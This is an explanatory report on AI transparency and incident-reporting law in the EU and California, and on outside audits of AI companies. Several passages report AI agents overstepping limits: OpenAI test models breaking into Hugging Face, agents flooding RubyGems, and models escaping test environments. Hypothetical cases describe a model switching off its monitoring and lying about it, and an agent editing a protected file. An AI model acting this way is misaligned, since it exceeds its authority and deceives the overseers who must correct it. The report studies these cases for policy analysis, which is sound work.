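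The definition of a deepfake that applies to professional users is broad. It includes people and events that aren't real but could plausibly exist, and it applies even if the maker doesn't intend to deceive. An advertisement that uses AI to make a product look better than it is may qualify, but a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower does not because it couldn't plausibly exist.

The rule for text has a much larger exception. A newspaper can publish an AI-written article without a label if an editor has checked its substance and the publisher takes legal responsibility for it. Checking only the spelling would not be enough. This exception makes sense if the aim is to have someone answer for mistakes, but it means readers can't assume a person wrote an unlabelled article.

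### How marks work and how they get lost

A visible label is the only kind of mark that people can notice without special software. It can be a caption, a spoken announcement or a symbol in the corner of a video. It is also the easiest kind to remove. Cropping the video can cut off the symbol, and a short clip from later in the video omits a warning that appeared only at the start.

Signed metadata is information stored in a file alongside the picture or video. The software that makes the picture or video calculates a digital fingerprint of it, adds a statement such as "made with AI" and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the statement came from the company that made the software and that nobody has changed the file since. But a screenshot creates a new file without the metadata, and many websites and messaging apps discard metadata when people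 upload a picture, so people can remove the mark by accident.

A watermark is part of the content. To watermark an image, software slightly changes the colours of many pixels, in a pattern that a detector can find but that is too faint for people to see. Because the pattern covers the whole picture, it can survive a screenshot or moderate cropping. Heavy editing or having another AI model redraw the picture may destroy it.

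A watermark in text has to affect the choice of words, because there are no pixels to adjust. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) describes one method. Before the model chooses each token, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes the green tokens slightly more likely. A detector uses the same rule to count the green tokens.

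If the lists are equal in size, about 100 of 200 tokens in ordinary text will be green. A watermarked passage might have 140, which would happen by chance less than once in ten million passages. If someone rewrites the second half by hand, the expected count falls to 70 + 50 = 120. A platform that flagged every post with at least 120 green tokens would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of every million human-written posts of that length. In a message of only 20 tokens, 14 green ones would prove very little, because at least that many appear by chance about 6 per cent of the time. This supports the Commission's decision to exempt very short outputs from marking.

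Independent experts drew up the voluntary Code of Practice for Article 50, according to Munch (2026) in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The code generally calls for developers to use several layers of marking. This is sensible because a screenshot that removes the metadata may leave the watermark intact. However, anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may be able to switch off all the marking. The lack of a mark is therefore very weak evidence that a person made something, even though a mark is decent evidence that AI did.

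### California's AI Transparency Act

California's AI Transparency Act (SB 942), signed in September 2024, deals only with provenance. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved its start date to 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50's. The Act covers companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors. They must put a hidden mark in the images, video and audio their systems make. The mark must identify the company, the system and its version, and the time of creation. Companies must also provide a free detection tool and offer users the option of a visible label. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

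The European rule also covers text and smaller developers, and it requires professional users to label deepfakes visibly. In California, the person making the fake video of the mayor could decline the label.

But California deals better with lost marks. Starting in 2027, the amendment requires large online platforms to check for provenance data and show users what they find, and bars them from knowingly removing it. The European Commission only encourages platforms to preserve marks. Developers can do little when a platform discards their metadata, so a duty on platforms will probably achieve more than a stricter duty on developers. From 2028, California will also require makers of new cameras and phones to offer an option for marking genuine recordings.

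The Act does not require chatbots to identify themselves. An older California law bans using a bot to deceive people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote.

### What experts want from a notice

MIT Sloan Management Review's *Artificial Intelligence Disclosures Are Key to Customer Trust* reports the views of an invited panel of academics and practitioners, assembled with the consulting firm BCG. It found that 84 per cent of panellists agreed or strongly agreed that companies should have to disclose to customers how their products use AI, though many panellists had reservations. The figure does not measure customers' own views.

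Douglas Hamilton of Nasdaq said that no good definition separates AI from other software, so companies may not know when to disclose. Sanjay Sarma of MIT was reluctant to require declarations without a list of the harms they are meant to address. Rainer Hoffmann of the energy company EnBW, who neither agreed nor disagreed, expected people to ignore the notices the way they ignore privacy statements. Amit Shah of Instalily.ai disagreed with the proposal, partly because constant notices could distract people from more important ones.

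Most of these objections are to disclosing every use of AI, which few panellists wanted. Laura Haaber Ihle, a researcher at Harvard, saw no need for a company to disclose that AI sorts its internal email, but thought customers should know if AI profiles them and makes decisions about them. Ben Dias of EasyJet wanted notices to explain how to reach a human who can review a decision. An applicant could act on that information, but Article 50 does not require it.

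*Transparent AI Disclosure Obligations* (2024) describes two workshops on a draft of the European rule. The 16 participants, students and researchers mostly in computer science, produced 149 questions rather than advice on what a notice should say. They asked who decides whether the use of AI is obvious, what degree of change counts as manipulation, and "Who cares?" The last question needs experiments to answer, but the Commission has since answered the first two. The developer must be able to show that the use of AI is obvious. Removing red-eye from a photograph counts as standard editing, but inserting a person who changes its meaning does not.

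### What labels do to trust and belief

Telling customers that they are talking to a chatbot can reduce sales. In *Machines vs. Humans*, Luo, Tong and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient staff and four times as much as inexperienced staff. When it disclosed at the start that it was a machine, purchases fell by more than 79 per cent, and customers thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Disclosing later in the call reduced the loss, but Article 50 does not allow that.

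Schilke and Reimann (2025) found a similar penalty for people who admit to using AI in their work. In the 13 experiments of *The transparency dilemma*, participants had less trust in those who disclosed using AI, and even less in those whose use was exposed by someone else.

These results undermine the panel's hope that disclosing AI use will build trust in a company, but they strengthen the case for a legal duty. If disclosure is voluntary, an honest seller loses customers to a rival that doesn't disclose. A rule that binds both removes the rival's advantage, if somebody enforces it. Lower trust is also not necessarily a failure, since the Commission wants people to adjust their trust to what they are dealing with.

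An AI label fails if it makes people doubt true and false content alike. Altay and Gilardi (2024) tested this in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made*, with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. The label made people rate headlines as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether or not the headlines were true and whether a human or AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. People were sceptical largely because they assumed that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

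Labels may also fail to protect people from persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies. They told some participants that AI had written the argument, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author. The arguments moved opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, although nearly everyone who saw a label believed it. This matters less for policy arguments than it would for the fake video, because an argument can be good whoever wrote it, while the video persuades only if viewers think the event happened.

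Labelling some items can also make the rest look more reliable. In *The Implied Truth Effect*, Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) studied warnings on false news, not AI labels. With no warnings, participants would consider sharing 29.8 per cent of false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, the figure fell to 16.1 per cent for those but rose to 36.2 per cent for the rest. AI labels could have the same effect, especially because so many marks are lost when content is copied.

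### Wording and placing a notice

The experiments suggest stating what the AI did, because readers of a bare "AI-generated" label tend to assume that it did everything. They also suggest disclosing the use of AI separately from whether the content is true. Epstein, Fang and colleagues (2023) compared nine possible labels in *What label should be applied to content produced by generative AI?* and found that people consistently connected "AI generated" with the use of AI, whether or not the content was misleading. A news programme that shows the fake video of the mayor should therefore also state that the event never happened.

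| Situation | Weak notice | Better notice |
|---|---|---|
| A parent asks a chatbot about medicine | "Hi, I'm Sam, your care assistant." | "I'm an AI system, not a pharmacist. Check the strength on the bottle before you give a dose." |
| An employer rejects an applicant | "We use innovative technology in recruitment." | "AI software scored your application, and a recruiter made the decision. Reply to this email to ask another person to review it." |
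| A newspaper summarises an article | "AI-generated" | "AI drafted this summary. An editor checked it against the article." |
| A news programme shows the fake video | A symbol during the first few seconds | "Fake video made with AI. The mayor never said this." (on screen throughout) |

The chatbot's notice should appear next to the box where the parent types, with the warning about strength repeated beside any dose. The label on the video should stay on screen throughout, so that even a short clip includes it, and should overlap the mayor's picture, so that nobody can crop it out without spoiling the image. The applicant's notice should be in the rejection, because that is when they need to know how to challenge the decision.

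A more specific notice is also easier to get wrong. If the recruiter only clicked "confirm" on every rejection, the specific notice would mislead the applicant, whereas the weak one would still be true. An employer should check what its recruiters actually do before writing the notice.

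## Reporting incidents

When an AI system causes, or nearly causes, serious harm, its developer may have to report the incident to an authority or the public. Lawmakers who require these reports have to define an incident, specify which models are covered, set a deadline, name the recipient and decide how much to publish.

According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), existing proposals conflict in both their design and their aims. The aim affects how soon a report is needed. Police trying to stop an attack need a report within hours, even if parts of it turn out to be wrong, while companies trying to avoid the same fault are better served by one written a month later, when the cause is known. In July 2025, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI. California joined them that September with SB 53.

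### California's definition

SB 53 requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report a "critical safety incident". The statute, as AGORA reproduces it, lists four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
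- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit such behaviour.

Under California's SB 53, deception is the only type of incident that can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. If a foreign government stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer might not have to tell the state until somebody got hurt. *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, by LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, interprets the entry on catastrophic risk as covering only harm above the law's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

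Earlier drafts of SB 53 were broader. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes made to satisfy the bill's opponents. One limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that result in harm, and another cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. A California Senate press release still gave "major cyber-attacks, or loss of model control" as examples of reportable incidents, without mentioning that they would normally have to be reported only if someone was hurt.

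### How soon to report

A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The 24-hour rule applies only to events that already meet the definition of a critical safety incident, and most of those require an injury. So a developer that had lost control of a model and expected it to injure someone the next day might have no duty under SB 53 to warn anybody, unless the model had also deceived the developer.

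Other rules use different deadlines. CSIS notes that New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, while SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice vary the deadline with the severity of the incident. Suppose that a company discovers an incident on Monday 1 March 2027:

| Rule | Deadline | Latest date | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, imminent danger | 24 hours after discovery | Tuesday 2 March | Police or another suitable authority |
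| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | Thursday 4 March | State officials |
| EU Code of Practice, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days after the developer learns that its model was involved | Saturday 6 March, if it learns this at once | European Commission's AI Office |
| US securities rule | 4 business days after the company decides that the incident is material | Thursday 11 March, if it decides on 5 March | Investors and the public |
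| SB 53, other incidents | 15 days after discovery | Tuesday 16 March | Cal OES |

The securities rule comes from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets. Merken and Scarcella (2026) explain in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* that it requires public companies to disclose cybersecurity incidents that are material to investors. Companies must describe the nature, scope and timing of the incident and its likely effect on the business. This is the only rule in the table that makes the details of an incident public within days. But it judges importance by the effect on investors, so a company might not have to disclose a breach that endangered hospital patients if the breach cost it little.

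Incident reports written on a very short deadline tend to get the cause wrong. The usual remedy is a brief first notice followed by a fuller report, but SB 53 lets developers amend a report without requiring them to. The first report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of the model. LawAI points out that SB 53 doesn't let Cal OES demand a technical investigation or a follow-up.

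### The July 2026 case

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing internal testing gained unauthorised access to the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI voluntarily disclosed this to the public, and Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents days later. State officials said the OpenAI incident didn't meet SB 53's threshold (Pho, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026), although many people would expect an AI incident law to cover it.

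Most of the definition didn't apply, since the public accounts include no death or injury, and no damage approaching $1 billion. Only the deception criterion might apply. It has an exception for tests "designed to elicit" deception of the developer, but OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test, which isn't obviously such a test, so the exception might not apply. However, the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and LawAI argues that no developer can judge this with confidence.

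Officials in California disagree on whether any incident of the past year was reportable. The office of Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that analysed SB 53, considers it unclear, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). This ambiguity is a serious fault in a reporting rule, because a secretive company could decide not to report an incident that a cautious one would report.

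It is also unclear whether SB 53 covered the model. LawAI says public data do not show whether the internal model mainly responsible passed the law's compute threshold. LawAI would require frontier developers to report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models, including those still in training. This makes sense because a model's training compute has little bearing on whether its break-in matters to the affected company.

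### What OpenAI asked California to change

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it became the first major AI developer to ask for changes to the law, which it wanted to strengthen. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants the law to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, including conduct that could "bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. OpenAI also asked for stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

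This change would very likely have made the July case reportable. The monitoring duty is valuable too, because a company that has to report only the incidents it discovers has a reason not to look for them. LawAI wants a similar duty to keep reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

Extending the law to unreleased models would achieve less on its own. Incident reports under SB 53 already include whether internal use was involved, so the law clearly covers some incidents with models that the public can't use. In the July case, the bigger obstacle was that nobody had been hurt.

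OpenAI's wording is also narrow. It describes the kind of incident OpenAI had just had, and would not cover a model that shut down a water plant without accessing confidential files. LawAI would require reports of four kinds of event, whether or not they cause harm: unauthorised access to unreleased weights, a model getting around its developer's controls, a cyberattack by a model acting on its own, and damage to critical infrastructure. It would also let Cal OES add to the list by regulation, since few legislators in 2025 were thinking of a case like July's.

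### The European duty

OpenAI also reported the July case to the European Commission's AI Office. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the office "without undue delay". By the definition that DLA Piper sets out, an incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these outcomes:

- a death, or serious damage to somebody's health
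- major disruption to critical infrastructure that nobody can undo
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious damage to property or the environment

An incident is reportable if it seriously injures even one person, whether or not anyone lost control of the model. Companies have complained that many of the terms are vague.

But even this definition may not cover the July case if read literally. Herbosch (2026) explains in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that legislators wrote it for AI systems with a specific purpose and never adapted it when they added rules for general-purpose models. "Property" seems to mean physical objects, and the break-in damaged none. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, both count serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but neither document binds a court.

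The Act also applies mainly to models on the EU market. The model mainly responsible for the July incident was an internal one that OpenAI didn't intend to release. OpenAI released another model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, while the incident was under way. Herbosch argues that Sol's part in the incident was enough to trigger the duty to report, and that a report then had to cover the internal model as well. If every model involved had been internal, OpenAI would have had a much stronger argument for not reporting the incident.

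A second incident shows that reporting depends heavily on how the company interprets its duty. In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a public software library, with hundreds of packages. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The report on the July incident is therefore weak evidence that the European duty works, because OpenAI had already decided to make that incident public and had little to lose by also telling a regulator.

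The AI Office can now put pressure on companies that read the duty narrowly. It gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By October it was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over break-ins by their agents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026), while lawyers disputed whether the Act covered such break-ins.

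Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools. Freshfields notes that the Commission's draft guidance on that article doesn't address general-purpose models. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, the faulty hiring tool that rejected applicants who had taken parental leave might have to be reported under Article 73 as a breach of fundamental rights. California's SB 53 would not require a report.

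### Three test cases

The differences between these definitions are easiest to see in particular cases.

If the child who received twice the intended dose of paracetamol became seriously ill, harm has already occurred. In a second case, a model under test obtains a working password for a water company's control system, but an engineer cuts its connection before it can log in. In a third, researchers build a test to tempt a model into misbehaving, and the model switches off its monitoring and denies having done so, but nothing outside the laboratory is ever at risk.

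| Definition | Child made seriously ill | Attack stopped in time | Deception in a staged test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No | Probably not | No |
| EU rules, as the Commission reads them | Yes, if the model is one of the most capable | Unclear | Probably not |
| OpenAI's request | No | Probably | No |
| LawAI's proposal | Only if the developer thinks it bears materially on public health | Yes | Probably |
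| SEC rule | No | No | No |

Nearly all the American definitions don't cover the case of the sick child, because their drafters were thinking about catastrophes. That limit is defensible for an emergency office, which can do little about a wrong dose. But if a thousand families received the same wrong answer, each would see only its own case, and the developer might be the only one who could notice the pattern. The European rule handles such cases better.

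SB 53 is right to exclude staged tests from incident reporting. Researchers run these tests to find bad behaviour, and if every discovery required an incident report, a developer could avoid reports by testing less. The results belong in the report released with the model. But if a model switched off its monitoring during routine work that wasn't designed to elicit such behaviour, that could be reportable as deception under SB 53. LawAI's phrase "circumvention of its developer's controls" needs a similar exception for staged tests.

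Tests can also reveal alarming behaviour that nobody was looking for. Merken and Scarcella write that an American company may have no clear duty to disclose such behaviour publicly unless it involves a data breach, affects investors, harms consumers or falls under a rule specific to the company's industry.

### Whether to require reports of near misses

The water company's case is a near miss, and the argument for reporting it is mostly statistical. Suppose that one in every 50 escapes from a test environment ends in an injury. The chance that the first 20 escapes all end harmlessly is 0.98²⁰, or about 67 per cent. If only injuries had to be reported, a regulator would probably learn nothing from those 20 escapes, although all of them would be evidence of the same weakness. The next escape would be just as dangerous, and the regulator would be no better prepared for it.

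Near misses are also easier to learn from, because the company still has working systems to examine and faces no lawsuits over deaths.

The most obvious drawback of reporting incidents is the volume of reports. If ten developers each filed one report a day, Cal OES would receive 3,650 a year. At two hours each, reading them would take 7,300 hours, or about four full-time staff, which a state the size of California can afford. But if only 12 of those reports described something serious, staff would read roughly 300 harmless reports for each serious one, and might well overlook it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list how to sort incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

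LawAI tries to limit disputes over what to report by listing observable events. This makes the duty clearer, but developers might still have to file many reports. For example, an AI agent that edits a file it was told to leave alone has bypassed a control, and agents may do this many times a day. It might be better to require an immediate report only when a model reaches, or obtains the means to reach, a system outside the developer's control. Developers could count smaller lapses and report the totals every quarter. The water company's case would then need its own report, while the edited file would be counted in the quarterly total.

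Herbosch would treat a near miss as reportable if it indicates a material increase in systemic risk. This threshold would reduce the number of reports, but it requires the same kind of judgement that made SB 53's deception rule so hard to apply.

Legal exposure is a harder problem, because a frank report might help a victim sue or give a prosecutor a place to start. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against a company that concealed known dangers or made false claims about its safeguards. Under the EU's Code of Practice, reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. Herbosch suggests that Europe could go further and protect reporting companies from sanctions, as aviation regulators do. Full protection would be too generous to a company that had ignored its own engineers' warnings, since it could escape punishment by reporting the incident. A regulator could instead agree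 not to punish a company on the basis of its report, but remain free to act on evidence it finds elsewhere.

Companies also need to face a penalty for failing to report incidents. The law firm Steptoe lists failure to submit an incident report as an example of a violation of SB 53, which carries a penalty of up to $1 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, that maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. A company that feared losing one large customer over a report might rationally risk the penalty, particularly if nobody else knew about the incident.

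Reports can also reveal weaknesses, and a description of the water company's password problem would be useful to criminals until somebody fixed it. This is a good reason to keep the first report confidential, as SB 53 does, but not for the state to withhold every warning. SB 53 lets officials share reports with the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies but not, LawAI notes, with other developers exposed to the same failure. A two-line warning that named the type of fault but left out the method would help those developers without helping attackers much.

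On balance, the case for requiring near-miss reports is good if the rule covers a narrow set of events and the first report is short. The drawbacks depend mostly on how legislators write the rule. Without one, governments learn about dangerous failures only when companies choose to report them or when the failures cause damage.

### What California has received and published

Cal OES's page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* describes a website where developers and the public can report incidents confidentially, but does not give the number of reports received. Cal OES must review developers' reports, which are exempt from the state's public records law, but may choose whether to review the public's. Soon after SB 53 passed, CalMatters (2025) observed that the law's transparency measures "stop short of full public visibility".

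The first public information should come from an annual summary. The State of California's register of official reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives 1 January 2027 as the due date and lists no earlier report. The summary has to combine and anonymise the incidents, which will be difficult with so few frontier developers. If Cal OES received only two reports in the year, almost any useful detail could identify the company, so the published version may contain little more than the count. A count of zero would be informative after a year in which, according to the Governor of California, models escaped test environments in dozens of incidents.

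In November 2026, the governor's office recommended that the state expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. In December, Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one. Lost Coast Outpost reports that the bill would also require companies to disclose incidents in which they lost control of a model, including cases like July's. The legislature can take up the bill in January 2027.

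Congress has not created a general duty to report AI incidents. A federal bill that Merken and Scarcella described in September 2026 would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. The bill, which its sponsor called a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", would therefore cover some behaviour before it caused harm, whereas SB 53 mostly does not.

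A federal reporting law would not necessarily require developers to file every report twice. SB 53 lets Cal OES accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal rule would not have to require reports to California, so the state could know less about incidents than it does now unless the federal government agreed to share the reports it received.

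## Checking that disclosures are true and that they change anything

AI companies write nearly all of these disclosures about themselves. An outsider can check fairly easily whether a company has published what it should. It is harder to find out whether the published account is true, and hardest to tell whether publishing it changed what the company does.

### How the Transparency Index scores companies

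The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which university researchers have run since 2023, measures how much companies publish. It has 100 indicators, each worth one point. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) has 34 indicators on what goes into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 on the model itself and 36 on its distribution and use. Each indicator has a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example. To earn the point for web crawling, a company has to name its crawler and explain how website owners can opt out, so "we collect public data from the web" should earn nothing.

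The researchers asked 23 companies to submit reports on their own practices, and scored 13. For six that did not submit reports, including Anthropic, Mistral and xAI, the researchers collected public information with help from an AI agent.

In the latest edition, from December 2025, scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney, with an average of 40.69. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, which sell mainly to other businesses, averaged 78, while a middle group that included Google, OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 36. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute, and the use and effects of their models. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its test questions, which matters because a model can score well on questions it has already seen.

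Every indicator counts equally, so a company gets the same credit for reporting how much water a training run used as for naming the outsiders who tested its model before release. A point shows that the company gave an answer, but not that the answer is true.

### Why the average fell from 58 to 40

The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index was 37 in 2023. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 14 developers on the same 100 indicators, and the average rose to 58. In 2025 it fell to 40. Wan and colleagues concluded that progress had deteriorated, and Stanford HAI announced the result in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025).

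The averages exaggerate the decline because the researchers changed both the indicators and the companies. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, they made several indicators stricter and added new ones. Every company failed one of the new indicators, on overlap between training data and test questions. A company that disclosed the same information in both years could therefore have lost points.

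Nine companies appear in both editions:

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Average | 55 | 49 | −6 |

The average score of the nine developers that stayed in the Index fell by 6 points. The other 11 points of the overall 17-point drop came from the change in companies, because the five developers that left had averaged 63 and the four that joined averaged 22. The average for the nine would have fallen further without large gains by IBM and Writer. The other seven all lost points, about 15 on average.

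Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it didn't submit a report in 2025, as companies that write their own reports score considerably higher. Meta did submit one, so this can't explain why its score halved.

Some of the decline is real. AI21 Labs published the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its model in 2024, but not in 2025. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74 to 30 per cent. But the 2025 scores predate both SB 53 and the EU's enforcement powers over general-purpose models, so they can't show whether either has made companies more open.

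### How a true result can mislead

In the earlier example, a company promised not to release a model that broke into 10 or more of 20 test networks, and reported that its model broke into 7. That figure would still be true if the company had run the test five times and published only the lowest result.

If the model has an even chance of breaking into each of the 20 networks, it will break into 7 or fewer in about 13 per cent of runs. The chance of getting at least one such result in five runs is 1 − 0.868⁵, or about 51 per cent. By running the test five times, the company could therefore get a reassuring figure about half the time for a model that breaks into 10 networks on average.

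A reader of the report could not discover this. Someone would have to find out about the other four runs:

| Who checks | How they could find out | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Outside auditor | The company hands over its test logs | The company leaves runs out, or does not let the auditor publish |
| Government inspector | The law lets the inspector demand every run | The agency has too few skilled staff, or does not know what to ask for |
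| Whistleblower | The employee helped to run the tests | The employee fears dismissal, or saw only part of the work |

These checks work better together. An employee can tell an inspector which records to demand, and an auditor can judge whether the missing runs change the conclusion.

SB 53 forbids developers to retaliate against employees who report a violation of the law, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but it protects only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company. Anonymity gives little protection, though, if only four people knew about the repeated tests. An engineer on another team would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who report what they reasonably believe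 to be illegal. Publishing the best of five results may be misleading without being clearly illegal, so that engineer would take a bigger risk by reporting it.

### METR's review of Anthropic's August report

The most detailed outside check so far concerns Anthropic's claims about how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. METR, a research group that tests AI models, has reviewed several of the periodic risk reports in which Anthropic discusses this. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about this risk. METR then updated its review to account for changes it expected Anthropic to make.

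In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated an acceleration by a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

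METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public sentence was true if the figure was 1.97, but a reader might easily have imagined 1.3 or 1.5. No outsider could have found the problem from that sentence alone, because it gave no estimate to check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

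### What Anthropic redacted

METR published a second document the same day, based on about 11 weeks of access to Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR had internal training metrics and benchmark scores for unreleased models, but did not ask for or receive access to the models themselves. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

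METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR acknowledged that readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

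The redactions probably matter more for some conclusions than for others. For its conclusion about speed, METR could publish an analysis of benchmark scores, which had been rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate. Under other assumptions about test difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. After seeing all the private evidence, METR still said that a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it, so the hidden evidence doesn't seem to have narrowed the range much.

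Readers lose more information about whether the acceleration will continue. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow progress. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR estimated that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the speed-up, but outsiders can't see some of the evidence it used to rule out other causes.

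Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster. For anyone worried about rapid AI progress, that is a serious reason not to publish the details, but it is not a reason to withhold them from a government. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the evidence.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that verification is the wrong place to start, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove. Cotra says evaluators should instead produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Unless they publish it, outsiders can't tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one, and companies may choose the friendly one.

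Cotra's example is METR's August 2026 investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Cotra believes that a careful reader of that report can interpret the evidence about as well as METR can. METR's report on Anthropic, published six weeks after Cotra's essay, fell well short of that standard. METR wrote both reports, so how much the public learns from an audit depends heavily on what the company lets the auditor publish.

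### Whether METR is independent enough

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious users. Instead, Anthropic lets evaluators see this information and publish their conclusions. It says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

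Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people being audited would normally have to step aside. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it.

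The charge about social ties is fair, but METR's conduct counts against the idea that it is captive. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for evaluations, though AI companies give it access and free use of their models. METR published its criticism of the August report at an inconvenient time for Anthropic, in the same month that the company planned to sell shares to the public.

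METR's lack of authority is a more serious problem. Anthropic could decline METR's requests for information, or end the arrangement if it disliked the results, regardless of METR's integrity. A law could change this by requiring companies to have an auditor and specifying what the auditor may see, as Illinois will start to do in 2028.

### SB 53 and the missing inspectors

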